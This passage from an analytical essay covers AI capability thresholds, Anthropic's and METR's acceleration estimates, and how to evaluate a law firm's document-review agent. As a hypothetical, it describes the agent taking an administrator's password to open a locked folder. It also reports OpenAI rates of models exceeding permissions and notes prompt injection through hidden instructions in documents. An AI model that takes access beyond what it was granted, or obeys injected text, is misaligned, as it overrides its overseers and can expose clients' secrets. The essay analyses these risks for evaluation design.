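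This matters because Anthropic's results have been close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to settle whether they had, given how much the choice of scale can change the result.

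On November 9, Anthropic published a safety assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because a company can meet the threshold based on a forecast. But a measure of how fast a company's models are improving does not measure any one system's autonomy or intelligence.

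It's also unclear how much difference crossing the threshold makes. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

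On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows such a pause even where it does not require one. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. If such a limit referred to the pace of progress, regulators would need an agreed way to measure that pace, and companies close to the limit would have a strong incentive to argue for a scale that favoured them.

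### Three cases at the boundary

Safety frameworks assess what a model could do, while effectiveness evaluations assess what a system does for a particular purpose, including its collateral effects. The boundary between them is not always clear, as three versions of a law firm's document-review agent show.

The agent finds an email in Spanish and pastes it into a public translation website, which exposes a client's secrets. This disclosure is a collateral effect because the agent made it during the review, so the firm should count it against the agent's effectiveness even if the agent found every relevant email.

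The model behind the agent can also find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, as GPT-6 Astra can when it has the right tools and access. The agent never does this during the review. If the firm switched to an otherwise identical model without this ability, it would get the same emails with the same side effects. The ability is therefore outside an evaluation of the agent's effectiveness at document review.

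Suppose the agent cannot open a locked folder, so it finds an administrator's password in an old email, opens the folder, and completes the review. If this raises its recall from 70% to 95%, an evaluation based only on recall would rate the agent more highly for breaking the firm's rules.

Taking access can reasonably be counted as a collateral effect too, because the committee's definition covers the effects of "the manner of meeting that purpose", and the agent used the password to finish its task. But the incident also shows something about how the agent responds to obstacles, which matters far beyond this review. A test in which every folder was open would not have shown this.

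OpenAI's test for this kind of behaviour gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a 0% result cannot rule out rare failures.

These figures describe conduct within tasks, so they measure neither general intelligence nor success at a particular job. They are more relevant to a buyer than a list of dangerous abilities, because a firm may be unable to use work that an agent finished by breaking the rules. Even a low rate could matter to a firm that gives an agent many tasks. If an agent exceeded its permissions in 1% of tasks, independently each time, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks.

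But OpenAI chose difficult or impossible tasks, and an agent may meet such obstacles less often in the firm's work. To find out how often an agent would take access it was not given, the firm would need to include locked folders and missing files in its own test. The agent's behavior in that test would be evidence of its effectiveness at document review. A broader safety evaluation would still be needed to assess how it behaves in other situations.

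### Whether fitness should include unused abilities

One view is that abilities beyond a system's purpose belong entirely in a separate safety evaluation. IEEE's principles support this by separating effectiveness from awareness of misuse, which requires the creators of AI systems to guard against all potential misuses and risks. Farmers and regulators make a similar distinction with ammonium nitrate. Farmers measure its effectiveness as a fertiliser by the harvest, and governments restrict its sale because it can also be an ingredient in explosives.

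Separate evaluations are also practical. A developer can test once whether a model could help make biological weapons, whereas a law firm has neither the expertise nor a good reason to run that test. Combining the results would also produce strange ratings. If an update taught the model advanced chemistry, its rating for document review might fall even though it searched emails exactly as before.

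The opposing view is that a sound judgement of an adaptable system's fitness must include what else it can do, because an AI agent can start doing something new in the middle of a task. A document-review agent is especially vulnerable to manipulation because it reads text written by strangers. Liu and colleagues cite attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document and an AI application carries them out. A hidden sentence in an opponent's email could therefore make the agent use an ability that the firm never wanted. IEEE's committee also wrote that people can make a balanced judgement about adopting a system only from a "complete view" of its impact.

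This argument is convincing for an agent that reads untrusted text and can send messages or run programs. It is much weaker for software that can only label each email as relevant or irrelevant, because even great skill at hacking could do little harm through those two labels. An unused ability matters to fitness when the deployment gives it a realistic way to cause harm. The firm can then combine the developer's safety results, as evidence of what might go wrong, with what it knows about the agent's access. Liu and colleagues' risk scheme works roughly this way, and they tell users to repeat the assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

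Even on the broader view, a capability score is only one input. The same model, with the same score, could be safe enough for one firm and far too dangerous for another.

### Forecasting

General measures also help predict what future systems will be able to do. A firm's own test of document review cannot do this once the best systems score close to 100%, because the score has little room left to rise. A scale that covers many tasks of different difficulty can track progress over several generations of models.

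If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in about nine and a half months. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, this would take about 11 months. The choice of tasks affects the estimate much more than the difference between those growth rates. If the horizon on a company's own work were only three hours, reaching 167 hours would take about 21 months even at the faster rate. The general trend can help the company plan, but it should measure its own starting point.

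Forecasts are especially valuable for safety because protections take time to build. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached by their existing models. Progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed can also meet the company's threshold. Waiting to observe a faster trend can be too slow, because the research behind it is already complete by the time it appears in test scores. Anthropic has acknowledged that it previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

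Outsiders can tell whether to trust such forecasts only by comparing them with later results. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of how future models would score but could not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.
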